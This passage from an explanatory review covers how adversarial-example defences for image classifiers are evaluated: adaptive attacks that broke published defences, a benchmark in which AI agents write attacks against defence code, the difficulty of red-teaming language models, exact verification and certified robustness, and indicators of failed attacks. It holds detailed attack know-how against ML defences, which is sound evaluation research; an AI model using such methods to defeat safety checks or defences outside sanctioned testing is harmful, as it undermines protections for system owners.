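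None of these changes would have broken all thirteen defences. More steps don't help against a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero, and removing the sigmoid from the codeword defence doesn't show how to attack the noise detector. K-winners-take-all and "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", two more of the thirteen, each needed a different attack. Tramèr and colleagues generalise this in an informal theorem that, for every attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. For example, a layer that computes log(exp(z)) returns z and so changes no label, but it can ruin the gradient. They therefore advise against copying adaptive attacks from earlier papers and conclude that no automated tool can evaluate every defence.

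Tramèr and colleagues' own results are also only upper limits on accuracy under attack. They attacked asymmetrical adversarial training, which gives each class its own detector. Accuracy fell to 11% when the detectors checked the labels of an ordinary classifier, but only to 37% when the detectors alone determined the label. They give good reasons, though not proof, for doubting that anyone could lower accuracy much further: the defence and the attack are both simple, and using twice as many steps with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

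### Giving the job to AI agents

Attacks of this kind require skilled people, and defences appear faster than specialists can examine them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work. Each agent is a language model that can read and write files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. It receives a defence's code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defence. Anyone can check the attack by running the classifier on those images, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

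The researchers started from more than 600,000 papers, identified 211 distinct image defences with public code, and managed to run the code from 46 of them. Most of the rest failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. Some papers have several implementations, so the benchmark contains 51 research defences. Another 24 come from a course on robustness testing, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to be as clear as possible. An agent breaks a defence if it pushes robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy.

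Asking a model to write the whole attack at once broke nothing, even with eight attempts. The researchers therefore split the job into four steps:

1. Run the defence as a function from an image to class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable.
3. Run the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend this to PGD.

| AI system | Course exercises broken | Research defences broken |
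|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The first two rows come from the March 2025 version, where the count of research defences for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 6 of 51 in the text but 9 in one caption. The last two come from the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of what an agent could do at the end of 2026.

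Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 did more than twice as well on research code. The exercises use the same kinds of defence, so much of the gap must come from the code. No model in the March version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old release of the TensorFlow library. The agents kept calling functions that this release doesn't have.

### What an agent's failure measures

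Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, completed the third step for 13 and the last for 11. Of its 40 failures, 20 came before the defence was running in that form and another nine before the agent had a gradient. In those 29 cases it never ran a gradient attack, so the failures don't show whether altered images could fool the defence.

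The later failures were more like those of a human tester. In one case, the agent had to supply a gradient for a step that didn't have one, so it wrote a function that returned the sum of the pixels. This function had a gradient, but not one that was useful for the attack. With some other defences, following the gradient brought the agent no closer to a fooling image, and it never found a way to repair the gradient.

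The benchmark also includes the error-correcting codes defence, which allows a direct comparison. In the March version, the best agent left it with 62.9% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues had brought it below 5% at essentially the same budget. The two tests may have used different implementations, but a gap that wide suggests that the agent's attack was weaker.

Other attacks may fail because the defence is robust. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, has 85.4% clean accuracy in the benchmark, so an agent has to push its accuracy below half of that, 42.7%, to succeed. The best agent reduced it to 57.2%. If its true accuracy under attack is above 42.7%, no attacker can succeed. The 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for the Mądry group's network would also count as a failed attack unless the network's clean accuracy was above 94%. A perfect agent would therefore score below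 100% by an unknown amount.

The scores over time suggest that weak agents account for much of the failure. The share of research defences that survived a single agent fell from 87% to 70% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4, and the defences were no weaker than before. Successes mean the same thing whoever finds them, and with the March version's agents an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74. That makes agents a cheap way to lower the ceiling on a defence's robustness, even when their failures are uninformative. (A success counts against the benchmark's copy of a defence. The researchers warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings.)

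Agents also complicate Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They were considering tools that run a fixed set of attacks, and someone can design a defence to stop any such set. An agent reads the defence's code and writes a new attack, as the specialists did.

### Why language models are harder to test

All these tests had a clear definition of success: a wrong label within a stated budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers lose this advantage when they attack language models. Harmful text has no formal definition, so another language model often has to judge whether an attack succeeded. No norm limits what an attacker may write, and text changes in whole words or characters, so gradients help much less. At the time, people working by hand still found stronger attacks than algorithms did, and companies changed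 their models without notice, so others could not repeat a test. A failed attack on a language model therefore leaves open whether a better search would have succeeded, as it does for an image classifier, and also what should have counted as success.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They accept that showing a real weakness is useful even when nobody can measure it precisely. They recommend narrower problems with exact definitions for scientific progress, and note that even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

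## Exact verification: comparing attacks with the true answer

The attacks described so far give only upper limits on robustness. For small networks, software can compute the true distance ρ or prove that no fooling image exists within the budget. Researchers have used such software to count how many of an attack's failures happened because there was no fooling image to find.

### Writing the network as a mixed-integer program

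Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the search for the nearest fooling image into a problem with linear conditions in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Only the ReLUs need special treatment. Suppose a unit computes y = max(x, 0), and x must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. The program adds a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four conditions:

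y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ u · a

y ≤ x − l · (1 − a)

When l = −2 and u = 3, setting a to 0 turns the third condition into y ≤ 0, so y is 0, and the second then allows only x ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ x + 2, which holds because x is at least −2. If a is 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ x, so y equals x, and the first then allows only x ≥ 0. Together, the two cases give exactly the ReLU.

The other conditions are the same as in the linear program of Bastani and colleagues, which searched only one combination of on and off units. In the one-pixel example from the section on LeNet, that program missed the fooling image at t = 5/3 because the ReLU is on there. The mixed-integer program also covers the case a = 1, so it finds that image and proves that no closer one exists.

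A ReLU whose input can't change sign within the budget needs no extra variable. In one digit-classifying network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify at an L∞ budget of 0.1, an average of only 121 ReLUs per image had inputs whose sign might change. For over 95% of the images, the solver reached an answer without splitting the problem into cases.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier solver that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The solver gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first lets the pair break the rule y = max(x, 0). It then repairs broken pairs one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs aren't enough. Each run checks only whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, so finding ρ takes a binary search. Tjeng and colleagues'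 program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard by building networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three true-or-false variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes at least one item in every clause true.

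Let each variable be a pixel x, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let 1 − x stand for its opposite. For a clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if any item is 1, and 0 if none is. With n clauses, the y values add up to n when the assignment satisfies them all. Pixels can also take values between 0 and 1, but another ReLU can penalise those, because x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1. (The penalty printed in the original proof is also zero at x = 0.5, so it doesn't exclude the values in between.)

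The starting image is grey, with every pixel at 0.5, and the budget is 0.5. The wrong class's logit is the sum of the y values minus n times the sum of the penalties, and the correct class's logit is fixed at n − ½. A fooling image exists within the budget exactly when the formula has a solution. A polynomial-time method for deciding whether fooling images exist would therefore also solve 3-SAT, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time. But this is a worst-case result, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

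### How far the attack was from the nearest fooling image

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with exact answers from Reluplex. Their digit network had three layers of 24 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They trained a second copy using the adversarial training method from Mądry's group. For each of ten images, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 targets per network. The binary search used the distance to the attack's fooling image as its initial upper limit and narrowed the smallest fooling distance to within 0.001.

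| Network | Targets solved exactly | Attack's average L∞ distance | True average | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |

The attack came close on average, but in many cases the true nearest image was 30% or 40% closer than the one it had found, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. The attack found the true nearest image if the researchers first moved the starting image slightly towards it, but random first steps didn't help much. The attack also tended to miss repeatedly on the same image. For one picture of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true distances for the different wrong labels were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. Trying several wrong labels on one image therefore gives weaker evidence than the same number of independent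 attempts would.

The average over solved cases is open to the same objection as an average over successful attacks. On the ordinary network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 for the 38 targets that Reluplex solved and 0.063 for all 90. The unsolved targets were therefore more distant on average, and nobody knows how close the attack came to the true minimum distance for them.

Reluplex found the exact distance to the nearest fooling image for 35 targets on both networks. Adversarial training raised the average distance for those targets from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Because the distances are exact, no future attack can change this result for these targets. On 7 of the 35, however, the nearest fooling image was closer after the training, by an average of 12.8%.

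### How many failures were correct

Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD and then their solver on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, which have 10,000 images each. Error includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Where the proved error is a range, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images. "Certified training" lowers a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The last three columns are calculated from the percentages.

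| Network | L∞ budget | Error found by PGD | Proved error | PGD failures proved correct | Proved wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 9,726 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 9,562 | 27 | 0 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 9,279 | 11 | 300 |
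| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial training | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9,026 | 71 | 0 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, certified training | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 6,919 | 285 | 1,645 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 8,932 | 114 | 0 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 7,581 | 442 | 7 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 7,421 | 309 | 0 |
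| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5,102 | 976 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified training | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 4,980 | 161 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network, certified training | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 2,240 | 77 | 31 |

The solver reached an answer for every image on five of these networks. On the small convolutional network at a budget of 0.1, 99.7% of the images PGD failed to attack had no fooling image in reach. At 0.4, the figure was only 84%. PGD failed on 82% of the correctly classified images at that budget, but only 69% had no fooling image in reach.

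PGD mostly missed images whose nearest fooling image was almost as far away as the budget allowed. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to PGD's starting point, because when the nearest fooling image is close to the edge of the budget, the gradient leads to one from few starting points. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many fooling images as possible just inside the budget, so that it looks robust under PGD when it isn't. Their analysis of the misses used one random start per image, so restarts or a stronger attack would probably have found some of the 976.

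The number of undecided images depends on the solver as well as the network. In the network with one layer of 500 units, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and the smallest 25% of the second's to zero. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 3.23%. For the original network, another group's verifier had certified 372 of the 1,645 undecided images. Combining verifiers image by image raises the lower limit on robust accuracy, just as combining attacks lowers the upper limit.

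### Certificates for larger networks

Larger networks need proof methods that take less computation. The usual one, bound propagation, calculates a lower limit on the correct class's lead that holds for every image within the budget. If the limit is above zero, no image within the budget fools the network. If it isn't, the network may still be robust on the original image.

Suppose one pixel may change by t, between −1 and 1, and the correct class leads by

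1.5 + t − 2 · max(0, t)

The true lead never falls below 0.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, takes the worst value of each term separately. It combines t = −1 with a ReLU output of 1, which can't occur together, and gives a lower bound of −1.5. Linear bound propagation keeps the connection between the terms. On this range the ReLU's output is never above the line (t + 1) / 2, which certifies that the lead is at least 1.5 + t − (t + 1), or 0.5.

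When a linear bound is too loose, branch and bound splits a ReLU into its on and off cases and bounds each one separately. Even interval arithmetic works in this example after a split. The lead is 1.5 + t when the ReLU is off (t between −1 and 0) and 1.5 − t when it is on (t between 0 and 1), so it is at least 0.5 in both cases. The method keeps splitting until it has certified every case, found a fooling image or run out of time.

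Verifiers of this kind won the field's annual competition in July 2026, as they had in 2025. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools on problems ranging from image classification to aircraft control. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, a newcomer whose makers describe it as "vibe-coded" (written by prompting an AI model), was close behind with 3,108.

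Proofs depend on software that can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or left out a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN did so once. The organisers can check a claimed fooling image by running the network on it, but they can't yet check most claimed proofs that way. They name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

A proof may also apply only to idealised arithmetic, not to the network as a computer runs it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) tested this with digit classifiers deliberately altered to behave differently on different machines. One had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The verifiers tested did not cover every way such a network might run. Ordinary rounding is much less likely than these alterations to invalidate a proof, but it can matter for images close to the border between labels.

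### Randomised smoothing

Another kind of certificate uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. Randomised smoothing, which *Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (2020) credits to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the label the network gives most often. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the network on its own.

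Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case this lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That stays above one half as long as the L2 size of the change is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Nobody knows p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit on p from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for instance, uses σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies, and allows a 0.1% chance that the limit is too high. If 90% of the copies get the same label, the limit is about 0.891 and R is about 0.31. If all 10,000 get the same label, R is still only 0.80. When the limit is below one half, the classifier abstains.

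Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being unjustified, so at most about ten would be expected to be unjustified in 10,000 images. Even the largest of these certificates also doesn't cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, because changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by that amount produces an L2 distance of 1.74.

### A lower and an upper limit on the same network

With both tools, a tester can bracket the true figure:

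certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The images between the two limits are undecided because both the attack and the verifier failed on them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives both limits for pairs of seven-layer networks with the same design. In each pair, one network had adversarial training, and the other had certified training with the first as its teacher. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, and the verifier was α,β-CROWN.

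| Images, L∞ budget and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% | about 94% |
| MNIST, 0.3, certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31% |
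| CIFAR-10, 8/255, adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | about 42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85% |

For the last network, at least 97.7% of the images on which the attack failed were truly robust (35.84 / 36.69). For the adversarially trained network above it, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from near zero to 41.99%. The "about 0%" entries are based on only ten images per network, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds each. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about six of the ten would have been misclassified or fooled by the attack anyway. But the verifier also certified none of the ten images for any of the paper's other adversarially trained networks, five in all, including the MNIST network that withstood the attack on 94% of images, so it was clearly unable to certify many images that the attack couldn't fool.

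The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is SortNet's 40.39%. SortNet's design guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any pixel, so if the top score leads the next by more than twice the budget, no change within the budget can alter the label. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) says networks of this family have been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget. Much larger networks on the public leaderboards keep over 70% accuracy under attack, but those figures are upper limits on the robust accuracy of different networks, so they can't be combined with SortNet's 40.39% to give a range for any one network.

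Certificates allow some firm comparisons that attacks alone can't. SortNet's lower limit of 40.39% is above the 36.69% upper limit of Melis and colleagues' certified network, so SortNet is more robust on these test images, whatever attacks appear later. The adversarially trained network can be ahead of SortNet by at most 1.6 points. In a separate test at 2/255, the brackets for two ways of training from a teacher overlap, at 65.20% to 68.38% and 59.80% to 69.97%. The second method does better under attack but the first has higher certified accuracy, so either could be more robust.

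Progress on ReLU networks at 8/255 has nearly stopped. Training with plain interval bounds, the oldest method in the comparison, reaches 35.28% certified accuracy, only 0.56 points below the best. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is about 0.5 points. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) also found that researchers commonly tune methods on the test images, and that tuning on separate images gave worse results every time. The certificates for the test images remain valid, but certified accuracy on new images is probably somewhat lower.

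### Whether the gap would stay small on larger networks

On networks that solvers can handle, when a good attack fails to find an adversarial example, there usually isn't one within the allowed perturbation. This may not hold for large networks, because the networks that solvers can handle are unusual.

Training for certificates makes a network easier to verify. Two of the MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested had the same design and the same budget of 0.1. The one with certified training had 121 ReLUs in doubt per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the adversarially trained one had 546 and took 136 seconds. A network with fewer ReLUs in doubt is closer to linear around each image, and gradient attacks work best on functions that are close to linear. Attacks therefore probably come closer to the true answer on networks that are easy to verify than on other networks.

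The evidence for this is mixed. On the tiny network of Carlini, Katz and colleagues, adversarial training made verification easier, and the verifier solved 81 targets instead of 38. They found no significant difference in how many ReLUs switched between the original and the fooling image, and the attack came about equally close to the true distance on both networks. In Tjeng and colleagues' table, PGD missed at least 285 images on the network with the most undecided images, but had only 11 known misses on the adversarially trained convolutional network, where 300 images were undecided.

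Network size and perturbation budget also affect how many images a verifier leaves undecided. Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN exceeded a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on networks with certified training. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it left 1.34% of test images undecided for a seven-layer network and 1.32% for a wider version. At 2/255 the shares were 6.58% and 14.33%, so the wider network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.28% to 74.61%. The larger budget left fewer images undecided, probably because training for it simplifies the network more. This training also greatly reduces clean accuracy, which was about 57% at 8/255 and 84% or 85% at 2/255.

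None of these comparisons included a defence that masks gradients. Very large logits, as in defensive distillation, can make PGD fail on nearly every image without changing an exact solver's answer. The small gaps measured on networks with working gradients therefore do not predict the gap for such a defence.

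## Six indicators that an attack has failed for its own reasons

Nobody can compute the true robustness of most networks, but a tester can still examine how an attack behaved. A gradient attack leaves a record of the gradient, loss and image at each step, and of the image it returned. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) search this record for six faults, each with its own indicator and remedy.

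### Two checks before the attack

The check for unavailable gradients fires if the gradient is zero for every pixel, or if the software returns an error when it tries to compute one. The usual remedy is to use a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. For a distilled network, computing the loss from the logits is enough. The check misses gradients that are tiny but not exactly zero, such as 10⁻³⁰.

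A gradient can also exist and be useless because the loss changes erratically around the image. Pintor and colleagues measure this with the variability

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| , 1 )

L₀ is the loss at the image, and the Lᵢ are the losses at s = 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of it, which is less than one colour level. The indicator fires when V is at least 10%. If the loss is 0.50 at the image and the losses at the neighbouring points differ from it by 0.02 on average, V is 0.02/0.50 = 4% and the indicator does not fire. When it does fire, the remedy is to average gradients over many random changes.

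V averaged 41% for a defence called k-winners-take-all and 100% for random input transformations. For the other models Pintor and colleagues tested, it was about 3% or less, so any threshold from 10% to 30% would have given the same verdicts. They chose the low end because they consider a missed fault worse than a false alarm. They run both checks on ten images and report the fault if even one image tests positive.

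### Four checks on the run itself

**A discarded fooling image.** Many attacks return only the last image they reach, even if an earlier one fooled the network and the last one doesn't. This can happen because PGD keeps changing the image after it succeeds, and a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of the four most-used Python libraries for such attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Wrapping the attack in code that keeps the best image fixes it. AutoAttack had a related fault. It returned the original image when it failed, which spoils any test that passes the results on to a different model.

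Four years later, Doldo, Everett and colleagues reported in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART still didn't check during the run whether it had found an image that fools the classifier. They were mainly concerned about wasted computation, since most successful attacks need fewer than ten steps.

**Incomplete convergence.** Pintor and colleagues write the loss so that the attack tries to lower it. Let L̂ᵢ be the lowest loss found up to step i of a run with n steps. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last k steps:

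D(x) = (L̂ₙ₋ₖ − L̂ₙ) / (largest L̂ − smallest L̂)

The indicator uses k = 10 and fires when D is at least 1%. Suppose the best loss fell from 5.0 to 1.0 over the run and was 1.2 ten steps before the end. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total drop of 4, so D is 5%. The attack was still improving and needs more steps or larger ones. In a ten-step run, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 100% whenever the attack made any progress. The indicator therefore rejects nearly every ten-step attack, regardless of whether it converged.

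A low D means only that the attack has stopped improving, which can happen before it reaches the highest loss. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with a fixed step size often cycles through the same images when it can't fool the network. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel has moved by 7 levels, the budget is 8 and the step is 3. At 8 the gradient points down, so PGD moves to 5, where the gradient points up and PGD returns to 8 without ever reaching 7. More steps can't help, but a smaller step or a different starting point might. Doldo and colleagues stop the run as soon as an image repeats, which saves up to 96% of the computation and gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run.

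**Success only on a simplified copy.** Testers sometimes attack a simplified copy of the defence, for instance one without its JPEG compression, and then try the resulting images on the real defence. This indicator flags a failure if the attack fools the copy but none of the images it produces along the way fools the real defence. The remedy is an attack whose loss accounts for every part of the defence, which Pintor and colleagues concede is hard to automate.

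**Failure with no budget limit.** If none of these checks explains the failures, the tester runs the attack on ten images without the projection step, which removes the limit on how much it can change each image. An image that fools the classifier must then exist, so even one failure in ten triggers the indicator. Athalye and colleagues included this among the warning signs they listed in 2018. The suggested remedy is a different loss function, because the attack has probably got stuck where the loss is flat or at a local optimum.

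### Seven defences and two controls

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original attacks on seven defences, used the indicators to find the attacks' faults, and fixed them. They used 100 images per model. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks had an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Model | Indicators that fired on the original attack | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
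| Undefended network (control) | none | 0% | no repair needed |
| Adversarial training (control) | none | 48% | no repair needed |
| Defensive distillation | no gradient, no-limit failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | unstable loss, discarded image, incomplete convergence, no-limit failure | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | unstable loss, discarded image, incomplete convergence | 32% | 0% |
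| Ensemble diversity | incomplete convergence, no-limit failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | incomplete convergence, stand-in only, no-limit failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | stand-in only | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | incomplete convergence, no-limit failure | 75% | 3% |

The discarding error alone had a large effect. On k-winners-take-all, the original attack found and then discarded a fooling image for 23 of the 100 images. Keeping those would have lowered robust accuracy from 67% to about 44%. On input transformations, it discarded a fooling image for 33 images, which is about as many as it had failed on. Some of these may have fooled the network only by chance, because that defence is random.

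The indicators also detected faults in APGD, a newer version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Pintor and colleagues ran it with two losses. With cross-entropy, it left the distilled network at 99% accuracy and "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" at 3%. With a loss based on gaps between logits, the figures were 0% and 68%. Each loss failed against one of the defences, and at least one indicator detected the problem each time.

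This is a weaker test of the indicators than the table suggests. Other researchers had already broken six of the seven defences, so Pintor and colleagues knew what to look for. They also checked their thresholds on the same models. Two controls are too few to show how often the indicators flag a sound test.

### How k-winners-take-all makes the loss noisy

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to make fooling images "evasive rather than eliminated". They replace each ReLU layer with a rule that keeps the k largest values in the whole layer and sets all the others to zero:

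φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values, otherwise 0

The number k is a fixed share of the layer's width, such as 10%. A tiny change to the image can push one unit out of the top k and bring in another with completely different weights, so the output jumps.

Suppose a layer has three units, A = 3.00, B = 2.01 and C = 2.00, and the correct class leads by A + B − C. With ReLUs the lead is 3.01, and raising C by 0.02 lowers it to 2.99. With k = 2, only the two largest units count, so the lead starts at A + B, or 5.01. After the same change C replaces B, and the lead drops to 3.00 − 2.02, or 0.98. The gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect this drop, because C is switched off there and the gradient with respect to it is zero.

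Xiao and colleagues proved that in a layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the change in input needed to alter the set of winners. They also argued that the network can still be trained because its output jumps much less often when its parameters change than when the image does. They knew of no smooth function that an attacker could substitute on the backward pass, and thought that the errors from any such substitute would accumulate from layer to layer.

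Averaging gradients over nearby points avoids the need for a stand-in. C is among the winners at about half of the points near the example above, and the gradient at those points shows that raising C lowers the lead. The average gradient therefore shows this too.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD with 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find fooling images only by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step, with noise about as large as the budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% on a normally trained network, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 13.1%. On an adversarially trained network it was 0.16%, compared with a reported 50.0%, so the defence had removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

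Pintor and colleagues' repaired attack took only 2,000 samples per step, which probably explains why it left 9% of images correctly classified. After the repair, the convergence indicator still fired on 6% of images and the no-limit indicator on 2 of 10, correctly signalling that a stronger attack could lower accuracy further.

### Attacks that hardly moved

Ensemble diversity averages the outputs of several networks, trained so that their probabilities for the wrong classes differ as much as possible. This method should not damage the gradient. The original test used ten PGD steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so the attack could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction. Raising the number of steps to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to 0%.

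Tramèr and colleagues had noticed other signs of trouble in the original results. The ensemble appeared slightly more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8% at a budget of 0.02). The original evaluation included many attacks, but several were closely related to PGD, so when one failed, the others were likely to fail too.

"Turning a Weakness into a Strength" proposes a detector with two tests. It rejects an image if random noise changes the network's probabilities too much, or if an attack needs too many steps to change the label. A fooling image near the border between labels should fail the noise test, while one far from the border should fail the step test.

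The detector's inventors had attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies the step size by the raw gradient instead of by the gradient's sign. When a network is confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller. With a step size of 0.01, each step then changes a pixel by at most 10⁻⁷, and 50 steps cover about a six-thousandth of the budget. Pintor and colleagues, who tested only one part of the detector, went back to using the sign and doubled the number of steps, and accuracy fell from 77% to 1%.

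Tramèr and colleagues broke the full detector with a simple search. They used PGD to make a fooling image x′ that the network mislabels with high confidence, and then mixed it with the original x:

α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

If the mixture passes the noise test but is too far from the border, a smaller share of x′ brings it closer. If the mixture is too sensitive to noise, a larger share of x′ helps. A binary search over α found mixtures that passed both tests and reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections.

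The remaining case is the only one of the seven that nobody had broken before. *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a detector that reads several internal layers of a network and can assign an image to an extra "rejected" class. Four of the people who wrote it also wrote the indicators paper, so they were correcting their own test. Their original attack took the rejection class into account, but it also left out the sign of the gradient. The convergence indicator fired on all 100 images, and the no-limit attack failed on all ten. Using more steps and a loss that kept the attack out of the rejection class lowered accuracy from 75% to 3%.

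### Six respected models and the no-limit indicator

Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six well-regarded models. Five came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, and the sixth came from its developers' own code. Only the no-limit indicator fired, and it did so for all six models. The table lists results for the cross-entropy loss first, then the logit-based loss.

| First author of the model's paper | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | No-limit attack failed on |
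|---|---|---|
| Stutz | 90%, 90% | 10, 10 of 10 |
| Carmon | 59%, 55% | 4, 3 of 10 |
| Sehwag | 62%, 57% | 4, 4 of 10 |
| Wu | 62%, 59% | 4, 3 of 10 |
| Ding | 47%, 49% | 2, 2 of 10 |
| Rebuffi | 64%, 65% | 4, 5 of 10 |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, and the attacks certainly missed images that would have fooled the classifiers. Their results also include two cases where only the no-limit indicator fired and the measured accuracy was far too high. APGD with the logit-based loss left "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" at 68% accuracy and deep neural rejection at 20%, and better attacks brought them down to 1% and 2%.

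But the adversarial images that the no-limit attack missed may all be far from the originals, while robust accuracy at 8/255 depends only on adversarial images close to them. An attack can work well over short distances, where the network is nearly linear, and still fail over longer ones. The indicator can also fire because the attack can't change the image enough. On ensemble diversity, the original attack took ten steps of 0.003, so even with no limit it could move each pixel by only 0.03, slightly less than the ordinary budget. Its failures there were due to the short run, as Pintor and colleagues say.

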